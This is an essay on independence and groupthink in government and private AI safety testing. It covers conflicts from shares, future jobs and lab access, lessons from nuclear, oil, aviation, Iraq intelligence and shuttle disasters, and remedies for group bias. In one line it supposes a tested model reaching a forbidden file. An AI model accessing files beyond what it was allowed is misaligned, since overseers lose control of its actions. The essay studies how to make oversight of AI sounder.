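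These recruits can lose a lot of money by changing jobs. According to NTV, Anthropic's roughly 5,300 employees owned shares worth $216 billion at the offering price, and newer employees had an average of about $20 million each. A CAISI specialist earning $169,279 a year would take 118 years to earn $20 million. A recruit could sell the shares she already owned and keep the money, but she would give up later gains and any shares she hadn't yet earned. Ian Hogarth, who chairs AISI, sold an early investment in Anthropic in 2023 to take the job. HuffPost Greece cites an estimate that this cost him at least $10 million.

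An OpenAI employee might not be able to sell her private shares when she wanted to, and no small-holding exemption would apply while she kept them. Shares also don't reliably show what their owner thinks of the company. Jacob Coxon, who has publicly accused OpenAI of reckless development, still held OpenAI equity when The Standard reported on him in November, although he had promised to donate its value to AI safety organisations. Section 208 would disqualify Coxon from testing an OpenAI model because of his shares, while his public accusations would at most raise a question about his impartiality.

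In June 2025, the US Army commissioned four technology executives as lieutenant colonels in its reserve. They were Shyam Sankar of Palantir, Andrew Bosworth of Meta, Kevin Weil, then at OpenAI, and Bob McGrew, a former OpenAI research chief who was advising the start-up Thinking Machines Lab. They could keep their private jobs, and officials said the four would not work on projects involving their employers.

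Part-time officials like these are usually "special government employees", who do temporary work for the government for up to 130 days a year. Section 208 applies to them, but the ban on receiving an outside salary for government work does not. Section 208 covers particular matters, not broad policy, so it wouldn't stop a special government employee from advising the Army to use far more AI. That advice could be worth a lot to all the companies that sell AI to the Army. The four executives advise rather than test, and they give the Army knowledge it would struggle to buy. The Army should be more reluctant to let people in their position write a test or set a threshold for a whole class of products.

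### Does the revolving door make officials lenient?

Research on officials who later join the industries they oversee has produced mixed results. *The revolving door and the SEC's enforcement outcomes* (deHaan, Kedia and colleagues, 2015) followed 336 lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American financial regulator. Lawyers who later joined firms that defend companies against the commission had generally been tougher in their government cases, perhaps because winning showed their skill. But lawyers based in Washington showed some signs of leniency.

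*From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) found the opposite pattern at the US patent office. Examiners granted more patents to the firms that later hired them, and those patents seemed lower in quality. The examiners were also more generous to other firms that might have hired them, which suggests a tester could be influenced long before any job negotiation begins.

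Both studies are observational, so they can't fully separate the effect of a possible job from other differences between officials. Like a patent examiner, an AI evaluator makes technical judgements about one company's product, and few outsiders see how she reached them. But an evaluator who finds a serious flaw might impress future employers, as a lawyer does by winning a case. This is more likely if people in the industry know what she found, so the halt on CAISI's publications may have weakened one incentive for its staff to be thorough.

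### Depending on the company under test

Even if everyone at CAISI sold their shares and promised never to work for a laboratory, CAISI would still need the laboratories' permission to test their unreleased models. Without making any threat, a company could respond to a harsh report by delivering its next model a week late or offering fewer versions without safeguards. The testers couldn't be sure whether they were being punished, and might soften their next report just in case.

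CAISI also now gets some of its political support from OpenAI, a company it tests. After the White House stopped CAISI from publishing, OpenAI and other companies lobbied to preserve its power, according to the Wall Street Journal story in the Hindustan Times. OpenAI may value good testing, and it may also prefer a familiar civilian team to intelligence officials who could slow its releases.

CAISI could make pressure over access easier to detect by recording when it asked for each model, when the model arrived and what the company withheld. A single late delivery would mean little, but repeated slowdowns after critical reports would give an inspector reason to investigate.

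Free computing creates a similar dependence, because finding out everything a model can do is expensive. METR refuses money from AI laboratories but accepts free tokens for testing, according to Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted*. A company that supplies the tokens can influence how thoroughly testers examine its model. A government team with about $10 million a year would find it hard to refuse free tokens, but it could at least pay for enough computing to repeat the most important tests.

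The Protos article is mainly about allegations by the writer Kevin Bass that METR's funding ultimately comes from people with a stake in Anthropic. Protos did not verify the allegations. The Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz has moved Anthropic shares into a non-profit vehicle and says he gets no personal benefit. Bass links Moskovitz to Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker that Bass says supports METR. Coefficient Giving is also the main funder of Transformer, which has reported extensively on CAISI and discloses the connection. Such links are a reason to check METR's work, but they don't show that anyone changed a finding.

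CAISI built the chemistry test DualChem with Scale AI, a company partly owned by an AI developer. The two work under a cooperative research agreement announced in February 2025, and four months later Meta, which develops frontier models, bought 49% of Scale. FedScoop reports that Scale has used DualChem to evaluate roughly 30 models, which on average answered about half the questions correctly, while the best reached about 67%. Models usually answered questions even when they had recognised that the information could be misused.

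Scale might favour Meta by choosing questions that suit Meta's models, or by letting Meta see the questions. It could also gain from alarming test results, because governments might then buy more tests. Scale's Max Fenkell told FedScoop that the company could build similar tests "over and over again" in other fields. He also said that analysing the results and making policy were jobs for the government. None of this suggests that Scale has rigged DualChem. CAISI might also have taken far longer to build the test on its own.

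CAISI could check for bias by writing some of the questions itself and keeping them from Scale. If Meta's models did much better than their rivals on Scale's questions but not on CAISI's, someone should find out why. CAISI could also ask chemists with no ties to Scale to rate how dangerous each question is, since those ratings affect whether a model's answer looks reckless.

### When one agency both promotes and polices

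A tester can also work for an organisation that gains when the industry grows. American agencies have tried several times to fix this conflict, called the dual mission, by separating the duty to oversee an industry from the duty to promote it.

In 1954 Congress made the Atomic Energy Commission responsible for both encouraging a private nuclear industry and licensing its reactors. By the early 1970s critics were accusing its managers of ignoring their own experts' doubts about emergency cooling systems. Congressional committees concluded that one agency shouldn't do both jobs, and in 1974 Congress divided the commission. The new Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over licensing and safety, and an energy research agency that later became part of the Energy Department took over promotion.

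The division didn't end the problem. The new regulator had a clearer duty but many of the same staff. After a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted in March 1979, a presidential commission under the mathematician John Kemeny found that the regulator had kept some of the old promotional attitude and had sometimes put the industry's convenience before safety.

**The Minerals Management Service**, an Interior Department agency, leased offshore oil fields, collected billions of dollars from them and inspected the rigs. On 20 April 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon rig killed 11 workers and started an enormous oil spill. The national commission that investigated found that revenue had taken priority over safety, and that the agency lacked the money and engineering knowledge to oversee deep-water drilling.

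Some staff also had personal conflicts of interest. A month after the explosion, the department's inspector general reported that staff in a Louisiana office had accepted gifts from oil companies in earlier years. One inspector had examined a company's platforms four times while negotiating for a job with that company.

The department split the agency into three, with separate bodies for leasing, safety and revenue. This removed the most obvious conflict, but the GAO reported in 2016 that the new safety bureau had not fixed long-standing weaknesses in its investigations and enforcement. A separate body also needs enough competent staff.

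Congress removed the duty to promote aviation from the Federal Aviation Administration's mandate in 1996, long before the agency approved Boeing's 737 MAX. But the agency delegated much of its certification work to Boeing employees, who checked the aircraft on the government's behalf while Boeing paid them. One 737 MAX crashed in 2018 and another in 2019, killing 346 people in total, after flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the planes' noses down.

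In 2020 the House transportation committee found that the Federal Aviation Administration's oversight had been grossly inadequate and that its managers had sometimes overruled their own experts in Boeing's favour. In one simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when the 737 MAX's MCAS flight-control software activated unexpectedly, a delay that Boeing considered potentially catastrophic. Some of the Boeing employees who represented the government knew about this but didn't report it. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the representatives who responded said they had felt undue pressure.

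A Transportation Department advisory committee was less critical, defending delegation as sound and concluding that the agency had followed its certification process. The agency needs manufacturers' engineers because it could never employ enough engineers to check every part itself. Congress kept delegation but gave the agency more control over the company employees who do the work. An expert panel reported in 2024 that Boeing's reforms had reduced the opportunities for retaliation against these employees but hadn't eliminated them.

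In all three cases, dividing the duties or changing the law removed a formal conflict but didn't supply the money, expertise or habits that good oversight requires. Separation may still have helped, since nobody knows how the undivided agencies would have performed. But anyone who proposes moving CAISI should explain who would staff and fund it.

### A testing centre inside a commerce department

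CAISI's supporters often defend it in terms that fit the Commerce Department's mission of promoting economic growth. In June, the Republican senator Ted Budd argued that its research "deepens America's AI competitive ecosystem" (Budd (2026), in *CAISI Letter*). Such arguments may help CAISI survive, but they could also lead people to expect its reports to be good for business.

CAISI, a testing centre inside the Commerce Department, reportedly told Anthropic, a leading American company, that its fixes weren't good enough. That is evidence against the simplest version of this worry, but the evidence is limited because it comes from one unnamed official, the NSA gave the same answer, and the administration was already in a dispute with Anthropic. An unwelcome finding about a company the administration likes would be stronger evidence.

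Lawmakers have also considered housing CAISI in the Energy Department, which inherited the Atomic Energy Commission's promotional role. Transformer notes that the department also has a supercomputing agreement with AI companies. An independent agency would avoid these conflicts, but it would still need a budget from politicians who want American AI to succeed.

The federal government could even become a shareholder in OpenAI. In July, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had discussed giving the government a 5% stake, according to The Standard's *Trump administration and Anthropic have not discussed the government taking a stake* (2026). At OpenAI's reported valuation of $1.25 trillion, the stake would be worth $62.5 billion, or more than 6,000 times CAISI's yearly appropriation. Section 208 wouldn't address this conflict because it concerns the interests of individuals, and Dana wouldn't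 own any of the government's shares. If the government takes a stake, the officials who manage it should have no say over CAISI's budget, staff or reports.

### Why disclosure isn't enough

Many institutions deal with conflicts of interest by disclosing them, on the theory that readers can then allow for the bias. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) tested this theory in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*. Volunteers estimated the value of coins in jars they saw only briefly and from a distance. Each received advice from someone who had examined the jar more closely.

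Advisers helped estimators judge how much money was in jars, which held about $18 on average. Some advisers earned more when the estimate was accurate, and others when it was high. In some of the pairs where the adviser gained from a high estimate, the estimator learned how the adviser was paid.

| How the adviser was paid | Average value the adviser suggested |
|---|---|
| For an accurate estimate | About $16.50 |
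| For a high estimate, without disclosure | About $20 |
| For a high estimate, with disclosure | About $24 |

Disclosing the conflict of interest made the advice worse. Advisers may have felt freer to exaggerate because the estimators had been warned, or they may have exaggerated more to offset the discounting they expected. The estimators discounted the advice too little, and they earned less than when they weren't told about the conflict.

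These advisers were volunteers playing for small sums, with no professional reputation to protect, so a government scientist who signs a report might behave differently. Disclosure can also discourage people from accepting conflicts in the first place. In later experiments reported in *Nothing to Declare* (Sah and Loewenstein, 2014), advisers who could choose whether to have a conflict were more likely to avoid one if they would have to disclose it. Publishing evaluators' financial interests could therefore encourage some of them to sell their shares, even if readers made poor use of the information.

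CAISI should therefore not treat a line such as "one evaluator formerly worked at OpenAI" as a substitute for recusal. If the team can't spare her, someone without the conflict could re-score a sample of her transcripts blind. Readers can't tell from a disclosure how much to adjust the result, but a second set of scores would give them some idea.

### Rules for private auditors

Section 208 doesn't cover private auditors, who will matter more as companies carry out the White House Accord. Two state measures, Illinois SB 315 and California AB 1405, address these auditors' independence. The California bill, as drafted in 2025, would require auditors to enrol with a state agency, which would publish their details and collect reports of misconduct. This would help clients identify auditors with bad records, but auditors would still want their clients to hire them again.

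The states could borrow stricter rules from financial auditing. Since 2002, American law has barred accounting firms from selling many kinds of consulting to the public companies they audit. A company must also usually wait a year before giving a member of its audit team a senior financial job, and a public board inspects the accounting firms' work. Equivalent rules for AI would stop a firm from auditing safeguards it had designed for a laboratory, and would restrict the shares auditors can hold and the jobs they can take next. If an Illinois or California rule omitted any of these restrictions, it would leave a gap that federal rules at least partly fill for government testers.

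Even under strict rules, the company chooses and pays its auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment with a different arrangement in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there normally hired their own pollution auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had others repeat some of their measurements. In the second year, these auditors also earned more for accurate reports. They became about 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the limit, and the factories reduced their pollution.

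The researchers changed several things at once, so the experiment can't show which change mattered most. Auditing AI is also harder than measuring smoke, and there may be too few qualified firms to assign at random. But a state could collect the fees from the laboratories, choose the auditor itself and pay another firm to repeat a few of the tests.

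## Does groupthink distort safety judgements, and which remedies work?

Rules about shares and jobs can't prevent groupthink, in which honest testers agree on a wrong answer because nobody pushes their doubts. Psychologists have found much less evidence for groupthink than its fame suggests. But they have learned a lot about how groups overlook what only one member knows and which ways of encouraging disagreement help.

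### Janis's theory

Irving Janis of Yale introduced the idea of groupthink in 1971 and developed it in books in 1972 and 1982. He wanted to know why capable advisers had supported disastrous decisions, such as President Kennedy's attempt to overthrow Fidel Castro by landing Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs in 1961. He compared several American fiascos with two decisions he admired, the Marshall Plan and the handling of the Cuban missile crisis.

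He theorized from this comparison that certain conditions produce symptoms in the group, and that these symptoms lead to faults in its decision.

| Step | What Janis expected | An invented example from AI testing |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions | A cohesive group; isolation from outsiders; a leader who pushes one answer; no methodical procedure; members with similar backgrounds; stress from a threat or a recent failure | Old colleagues test a secret model, and their director wants to clear it by Friday |
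| Symptoms | Feeling invulnerable; belief in the group's own morality; explaining away warnings; stereotypes of opponents; pressure on dissenters; self-censorship; an illusion of unanimity; "mindguards" who keep unwelcome information out | A tester deletes a doubt from her draft, and the others take her silence for agreement |
| Faults | Few alternatives considered; little study of the risks; no second look at rejected options; a poor and biased search for information; no contingency plan | Nobody asks whether a low score means weak elicitation |

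As Aldag (2022) points out in *Groupthink*, Janis wanted to see nearly all the symptoms, together with the conditions and the faults, before diagnosing groupthink. He also had highly stressful decisions in mind, so a routine test of a minor model wouldn't qualify, although a hurried test during a dispute with the White House might.

### Cohesion matters less than the leader

In *Alive and Well after 25 Years*, Esser (1998) found only 11 laboratory studies of groupthink from the theory's first 25 years, and none tested its whole causal chain.

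Janis considered cohesion the most important condition for groupthink. Some researchers created it by grouping friends together, and others by falsely telling strangers that their personalities were compatible. Cohesion had weak effects or none, and in three studies people in cohesive groups censored themselves less than others did. A separate analysis of nine experiments found no overall link between cohesion and the quality of decisions.

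The evidence about leaders is stronger. Groups whose leader pushed a solution generally considered fewer alternatives and mentioned fewer of the available facts. In a 1985 study by Carrie Leana, groups tended to accept a solution their leader stated early, even though members privately agreed with it less. Poor procedures also did some harm, especially in cohesive groups.

Studies of real decisions have found similar results. In 1992, Philip Tetlock and colleagues compared ten government decisions and found that faults in how a group was organised strongly predicted how much it sought agreement, while its cohesion hardly did. But researchers usually pick such cases because they ended badly, and knowing the outcome may make symptoms of groupthink easier to find.

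Esser thought it was too early to say whether the theory was valid. Aldag is harsher, and cites a 2000 experiment in which Won-Woo Park tested 23 of the theory's predictions. The results supported two of them and significantly contradicted seven. Aldag also complains that people call any bad group decision groupthink, which makes the theory impossible to disprove. Turner and Pratkanis (1998), in *Twenty-Five Years of Groupthink Theory and Research*, found it ironic that people accepted a warning about conformity without checking the evidence.

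Aldag has the stronger argument about the theory as a whole. The finding about leaders is more reliable because several researchers found it using different tasks. The head of an AI assessment team should therefore hear from staff before giving an opinion, but needn't worry about them socialising with each other.

### What only one member knows

Suppose an engineer knows that a tool crashed during half the runs, a biologist noticed odd refusals in one log, and a third tester heard that the developer replaced the model on Tuesday. None of these facts is alarming alone, but together they suggest the team should throw out the model's low score and start again. That will happen only if all three speak up.

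Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, studied this problem by asking students to choose a student president from three imaginary candidates. The students read about the candidates and then met in groups of four. Candidate A had eight strengths, B and C had four each, and each of the three had four weaknesses.

Some groups received all the information. In the others, each student learned only two of A's strengths but all four of A's weaknesses. In one version, each student also learned all four of B's strengths and only one of B's weaknesses. B therefore looked better to each student, although the four together had enough information to see that A was best.

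Fully informed groups chose option A 83% of the time, according to Open Textbooks for Hong Kong. When the information was split among members, only about 18% of groups chose it. Discussion mostly confirmed what the students already believed.

Facts that everyone knows are more likely to come up in a group discussion, partly because more people can mention them. If each member of a four-person team has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact she knows, a fact known to all four will come up 76% of the time (1 − 0.7^4), but a fact known to only one will come up 30% of the time. People also tend to mention facts that support their current choice. Once someone has raised a familiar fact, the others may repeat it, which makes it seem more important.

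Lightle, Kagel and Arkes repeated the experiment but paid the students for choosing the right candidate, which gave them a reason to care who won. Each characteristic also had a stated value, so the students couldn't reasonably disagree about what counted as a strength. The groups still found the best candidate less often than they would have by guessing.

A 2012 meta-analysis by Li Lu, Connie Yuan and Poppy McLeod combined 65 studies covering 3,189 groups. Groups whose facts were scattered among their members were eight times less likely to find the best answer than groups whose members all had every fact. They also mentioned many more of the facts everyone knew than of the facts only one person knew. The difference was about two standard deviations, which is very large by the standards of psychology. Groups that discussed more of the facts only one person knew made better decisions.

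The time a group spends on what everybody already knows doesn't seem to matter much. Winquist and Larson (1998), in *Information pooling*, asked three-person groups to work out which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. Only the amount of unshared information they discussed affected how well they chose. A chair who wants to improve a meeting should therefore focus less on cutting off repetition and more on asking each person for something new.

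Most of these experiments used students who had never met and would never see the consequences of their choice. But doctors have the same difficulty. In 2000, Caryn Christensen and colleagues studied 24 hospital teams, each with two doctors and a medical student, whose members had seen different parts of a patient's interview. The teams made more wrong diagnoses when the correct answer depended on combining facts that different members had.

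AI testers have some advantages over these groups. They can search the logs for facts that nobody mentioned, and they may have days instead of minutes. They also know each other, which seems to help and is another reason not to break up a friendly team. Gruenfeld, Mannix and Neale, in *Group composition and decision making*, found that groups containing people who knew each other solved a mystery more often than groups of strangers when the important clues were divided among the members, but strangers did better when everyone had all the clues.

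Whether a group thinks a question has a provable answer also matters. *Discovery of Hidden Profiles by Decision-Making Groups* reports that groups solving a murder mystery were more likely to find the murderer if they believed they had enough evidence to prove who did it than if they thought they could only make a judgement. Testers can prove whether a model reached a forbidden file, but they have to judge whether a 30% success rate makes it too dangerous, so they should expect more trouble discussing the threshold than the score.

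No published study seems to have tried any of this on government AI evaluators. A team could run a small study on itself by giving its members different parts of an old test file with a known fault and seeing whether they find the fault together.

### Five reviewers with one blind spot

Reviews can also fail before the reviewers meet, because discussion can't bring out a fact that nobody noticed. If five reviewers each have a 20% chance of missing a serious fault in an assessment, and their mistakes are independent, all five will miss it about 0.03% of the time (0.2^5). An official who sees five signatures on a report might reasonably feel reassured.

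Now suppose that half of each reviewer's misses come from a blind spot they all share. Perhaps they learned the same elicitation methods and never think to try a certain tool. In 10% of cases the fault lies in the blind spot, and everyone misses it. In the other 90%, each reviewer misses it independently about 11% of the time, which keeps the individual miss rate at 20%. The chance that all five miss the fault is:

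0.1 + 0.9 × (0.111)^5 ≈ 0.10002

All five therefore miss it about 10% of the time, roughly 300 times as often as the independent reviewers would, even though each reviewer is as accurate as before.

| Reviewers | Chance that all miss the fault |
|---|---|
| Five with independent errors | 0.03% |
| Five with the shared blind spot | 10% |
| Ten with the shared blind spot | 10% |
| Four with the shared blind spot and one outsider who misses 20% of faults | 2% |
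| Four with the shared blind spot and one outsider who misses half of all faults | 5% |

Even a rather poor reviewer from outside would help a lot if she didn't share the team's blind spot, whereas another five reviewers from the same background would add almost nothing. The calculation also assumes that the team acts when one person finds the fault. Adding the outsider makes no difference if the other four outvote her.

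Nobody knows how much of the error in AI assessments comes from shared blind spots, and the 50% here is invented. But a team could estimate the share by planting 50 known faults in old test files and having five reviewers look for them separately. If the reviewers made independent errors, together they would almost certainly find every fault. With the shared blind spot above, all five would miss the same five or so faults. The exercise would reveal only blind spots that the person planting the faults doesn't share, so someone outside the team should choose them.

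### The intelligence on Iraq's weapons

In October 2002, American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. They did so in a National Intelligence Estimate, their most authoritative type of joint assessment. The United States and its allies invaded the following March but found no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons.

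The Senate Intelligence Committee examined the estimate in a July 2004 report. According to *IRAQ INTELLIGENCE FAILURES* (Kerr, 2004), the committee concluded that the agencies' main judgements either overstated the underlying intelligence or were not supported by it. It blamed "group think" for much of this. Analysts presumed that Iraq had active weapons programmes, partly because it had hidden them before 1991. They usually assumed the worst when Iraq bought equipment that had both civilian and military uses. They dismissed informants who denied that weapons existed as lying or uninformed. When United Nations inspectors found no biological weapons work at a suspected plant, analysts attributed this to the inspectors' inexperience and Iraqi deception.

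The agencies already had remedies for groupthink, including red teams and devil's advocates, but the committee found no sign that anyone had used them to question the main assumption. The CIA did ask contractors to study some aluminium tubes that it believed Iraq wanted for enriching uranium. The contractors finished in one day, saw only what the CIA gave them and didn't question the other agencies. The committee considered their work an example of groupthink.

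The agencies also rushed the estimate, finishing it in less than three weeks instead of the normal three to six months and skipping the usual review by outside experts. A senior official later told the committee that such experts would only have formed "an amen chorus". He may have been right, because many people outside the government made the same assumption. His remark defends the agencies, but it also points to a problem with how they chose experts.

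The committee called another fault "layering". Analysts thought a certain kind of tanker truck might indicate chemical weapons activity. They inferred from the trucks that Iraq was moving chemical weapons, and then from the supposed movements that it was making them and had up to 500 tons, dropping the doubts about each step as they took the next. If each of three steps has a 70% chance of being right when the earlier ones are right, the chance that all three are right is only about 34%. Evaluators of an AI can make the same mistake if they assume that the elicitation was adequate, that the simulated network resembles real ones and that attackers have limited skill, and then report only the reassuring conclusion.

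This is an incomplete case of groupthink by Janis's standard, because the analysts worked in several agencies and some of them disagreed in writing. The Air Force doubted that Iraq's small drones were meant to deliver biological weapons, and the committee found this view closer to the evidence than the main text. "Shared presumption" describes the problem better. The committee found no evidence that political pressure had changed the judgements, though some of its Democratic members thought the report had played down the pressure on analysts.

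The Air Force's objection appeared in a footnote, where a busy reader could miss it. An AI assessment should put a serious disagreement in its summary, next to the conclusion it challenges.

### Challenger and Columbia

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Cold weather had stiffened the rubber O-rings that sealed the joints of its booster rockets, which let hot gas escape.

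The evening before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had advised NASA against launching below 53°F (12°C), the coldest temperature at which a shuttle had flown. After NASA officials challenged them, Thiokol's managers asked for a private discussion. One told the head of engineering to "take off your engineering hat and put on your management hat". The managers then approved the launch over the engineers' objections. According to the presidential commission that investigated, the officials who made the final decision never heard about the dispute.

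Esser counts this as groupthink. He and a colleague classified 88 statements in the commission's report and found that twice as many fitted the theory as contradicted it. The proportion that fitted was higher in the last 24 hours before the launch. But the commission was trying to explain a disaster, so its report contains more about what went wrong. Nobody seems to have done the same count for a launch that went well.

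The sociologist Diane Vaughan gave a different explanation in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). NASA had designed the joints so that hot gas wouldn't damage the O-rings. When engineers found damage after a flight in 1981, they studied it and decided that the risk was acceptable. More damage followed on later flights, and each safe return made the damage look more normal. Vaughan called this the "normalization of deviance". She found that people had mostly followed NASA's rules, and that the causes were years of decisions and the organisation's culture rather than one group in one meeting.

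Her account better explains why a known fault seemed tolerable, since the fault had passed years of reviews by many different people. The last meeting still mattered, because Thiokol's managers changed their minds under pressure from their customer, and a better discussion might have saved the crew. The group also failed to combine facts it already had, because its members left out flights without O-ring damage. The full record showed damage on all four launches below 65°F (18°C), but on only three of the 20 warmer ones.

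Seventeen years later, NASA repeated much of this. A piece of insulating foam hit Columbia's wing during its launch in January 2003, and the shuttle broke up on its return, killing another seven people. Foam had fallen off on many earlier flights, although the design rules forbade it, and managers had come to see it as a maintenance problem. Engineers wanted photographs of the wing in orbit, but managers didn't obtain them. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board complained that engineers had to prove the shuttle was unsafe, when managers should have had to prove it was safe.

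The board recommended a separate technical authority that would own the safety requirements and approve every exception to them, so that a programme manager could no longer excuse a fault to keep a launch date. NASA headquarters would fund the authority directly, and it would have no responsibility for costs or schedules.

AI assessments could easily drift as NASA's did. A model slightly exceeds a threshold, the government clears it with an explanation, and nothing terrible happens. The next model goes a little further over, and officials compare it with the last model instead of the original threshold. Better meetings wouldn't prevent this. Someone outside the release process should keep a list of every exception and compare each new one with the original threshold.

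### Can someone play the dissenter?

Many organisations try to prevent groupthink by appointing a devil's advocate, who argues against the favoured option whatever she really thinks. In a 1990 meta-analysis of the early experiments on this technique, Charles Schwenk found that people made better decisions after hearing a devil's advocate than after receiving one expert recommendation that nobody challenged.

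More recent research partly supports him. According to *Uncovering hidden profiles*, groups with a devil's advocate made better choices than groups that simply talked, but they had more personal conflict, which could make a decision harder to carry out. The benefit may also be smaller when the important facts are more scattered among the members.

Sincere dissenters seem to do better than devil's advocates. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, compared a person who sincerely disagreed with three kinds of devil's advocate: one who argued for what she believed, one who argued against it, and one whose opinion nobody knew. The sincere dissenter led people to produce more and better solutions than any of the advocates. In an earlier study, a devil's advocate had mostly made people think of further arguments for their original view. People who know that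 objections are staged can answer them without seriously considering that they themselves might be wrong.

These results are compatible, because Schwenk compared a devil's advocate with no challenge, while Nemeth compared one with a real dissenter. A team might also use both a devil's advocate and real dissent. *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment* (2009) describes three-person groups deciding whether to keep putting money into a losing choice. Groups were less inclined to persist if their members had disagreed at the start and one of them also played devil's advocate.

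An assessment team should therefore look for someone who really disagrees before appointing someone to pretend. It could ask its members privately or use an outside board. For teams that can't find anyone, a dissent researcher interviewed in Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making* suggests spending several days writing out why the decision is wrong and then answering questions about it. That would take up a good part of a 30-day review, so it makes sense mainly for systems that could do great harm.

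### Private judgements first

Asking people to write down their judgements before a meeting takes little effort. It reveals disagreements that might otherwise stay hidden and stops the director's opinion from influencing everyone else's. It also gives a later reviewer a record of who changed their mind.

People who have formed a preference tend to judge new facts by whether they fit it. Experiments suggest that, for this reason, almost half of groups whose members hold different information would still choose wrongly even if they shared every relevant fact. In 2010, Andreas Mojzisch and Stefan Schulz-Hardt found that people who learned each other's preferences at the start paid less attention to the information and made poorer decisions.

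The team can reduce this problem by discussing the evidence before opening the sealed verdicts. Each tester could first report what she alone did or saw, such as a crashed tool or a strange transcript. Junior staff should probably speak first, since people with less standing in a group are less likely to raise a fact that nobody else knows. After everyone has reported, the team would open the verdicts and discuss why they differ.

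Delphi is a more formal version, developed at the RAND Corporation during the Cold War. Experts give estimates anonymously, see a summary of everyone's answers and perhaps their reasons, and then revise their own. Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed the experiments in 1999 and found that Delphi groups were more accurate than ordinary discussion groups in five studies, less accurate in one and equally accurate in two. Delphi groups also usually did better than a simple average of people's first estimates.

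The Delphi method suits questions with a numerical answer, such as how likely a model is to help a novice make a dangerous chemical. Anonymity will be imperfect in a team with only two chemists. And if all the experts share a blind spot, they can still agree on a wrong answer.

### Premortems, red teams and structured methods

In a **premortem**, a technique the psychologist Gary Klein made popular, a team imagines that its plan has already failed and each member writes down why. Before clearing a model, testers might imagine that criminals have used it to shut down a hospital. Somebody may then feel free to mention a weakness that would otherwise have sounded disloyal. Klein and two colleagues reported in 2010 that a premortem reduced students' confidence in a plan for a flu epidemic more than criticising the plan did. Lower confidence would help an overconfident team, but it might lead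 a nervous one to raise a false alarm.

**Red teams** are separate groups that challenge an assessment by looking for evidence that its conclusion is wrong. AI companies also use the term for people who attack a model. A red team needs time, the raw logs and freedom to talk to everyone involved, all of which the CIA's contractors lacked. Its members also need open minds. In 1976 the CIA let outside experts, known as Team B, challenge its estimates of Soviet power. Many of them already thought the agency too complacent, and they made alarming claims that later proved exaggerated. A red team made up of people who believe every frontier model is dangerous would probably exaggerate too.

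**Structured methods** make analysts follow fixed steps. In the "analysis of competing hypotheses", an analyst lists several explanations, checks each piece of evidence against all of them and looks for the explanation with the least evidence against it. The method seems a good way to avoid mistakes like those over Iraq, and American and British agencies have taught it for years.

In 2019, Mandeep Dhami, Ian Belton and David Mandel tested the analysis of competing hypotheses on 50 intelligence analysts, randomly assigning some to use the method and others not to. Those who used it didn't follow all its steps. The evidence that it reduced confirmation bias, the habit of favouring evidence for what one already believes, was mixed, and there were some signs that it made judgements less consistent and less accurate. The study was small and used only one task, but its participants were professionals,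 so the result is more relevant to AI testers than most of the research on students. In an earlier study, Mandel and others found that averaging several analysts' estimates improved accuracy more reliably than teaching them the method.

A team short of time should probably start by having each member judge privately and share their evidence, then average any numerical estimates. It could also hold each member accountable for the result. In a 1991 experiment, people who expected to account for their group's decision found it harder to agree, shared influence more equally and took fewer risks. Having testers sign assessments by name might have a similar effect, although fear of blame could also make them too cautious.

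### Putting an objection on record

A tester may lose the argument and still believe that the team is about to clear a dangerous system. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has formal procedures for staff in a similar position. Before the agency issues a document, an employee who helped to prepare it can file a non-concurrence, refusing to agree and attaching her reasons. The manager who signs the document has to respond in writing.

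If the agency has already taken a position, she can file a "differing professional opinion". A senior manager appoints a small panel of people who weren't closely involved, and she can suggest one of its members. The panel examines her argument and reports to the manager, who decides in writing. She can then appeal to a more senior official. If she wants, the agency can publish the file after removing anything sensitive.

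Michael Peck, a former inspector at the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California, used this procedure in 2013. He argued that the plant should shut until its owner showed that important equipment could survive earthquakes on nearby faults, including a newly discovered one. The panel disagreed, and the agency rejected his appeal the next year. It then published the documents, so engineers outside the agency could read both sides and judge the agency's answer.

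The procedure may not change anyone's mind, and the agency's managers still choose most of the panel and make the decision. Some employees have also said that raising objections damaged their careers. But the procedure gives a dissenter more than a sympathetic conversation would, because someone has to answer her evidence and record the answer.

CAISI doesn't seem to have published a similar procedure, but it could adopt a short version for its tests. A tester would state in writing which conclusion she disputes, her evidence and what further test might settle the question. Someone who hadn't worked on the assessment would reply in writing within a few days, and both the objection and the reply would go to whoever decides whether to clear the AI. For a classified test, someone in another agency with the right security clearance could reply.

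### When a tester has to go outside

A tester whose objection is suppressed may need legal protection to report it elsewhere. The Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 bars most federal agencies from punishing employees who disclose lawbreaking, gross mismanagement, abuse of authority or a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety. In 2012 Congress made clear that the Act can protect employees who disclose efforts to distort or suppress technical information, if they reasonably believe those efforts will lead to one of these harms.

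The law protects reports of serious wrongdoing or danger, but not every scientific disagreement. A CAISI tester who revealed that an official had hidden a model's ability to attack power stations would therefore have a strong case, but one who thought her colleagues should have done 50 runs instead of 20 probably wouldn't. So a team also needs an internal procedure for handling such disagreements.

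The 1989 law doesn't cover NSA employees, but other rules give them narrower protection if they go to an inspector general or the congressional intelligence committees. None of these rules allows an employee to give classified results to a journalist.

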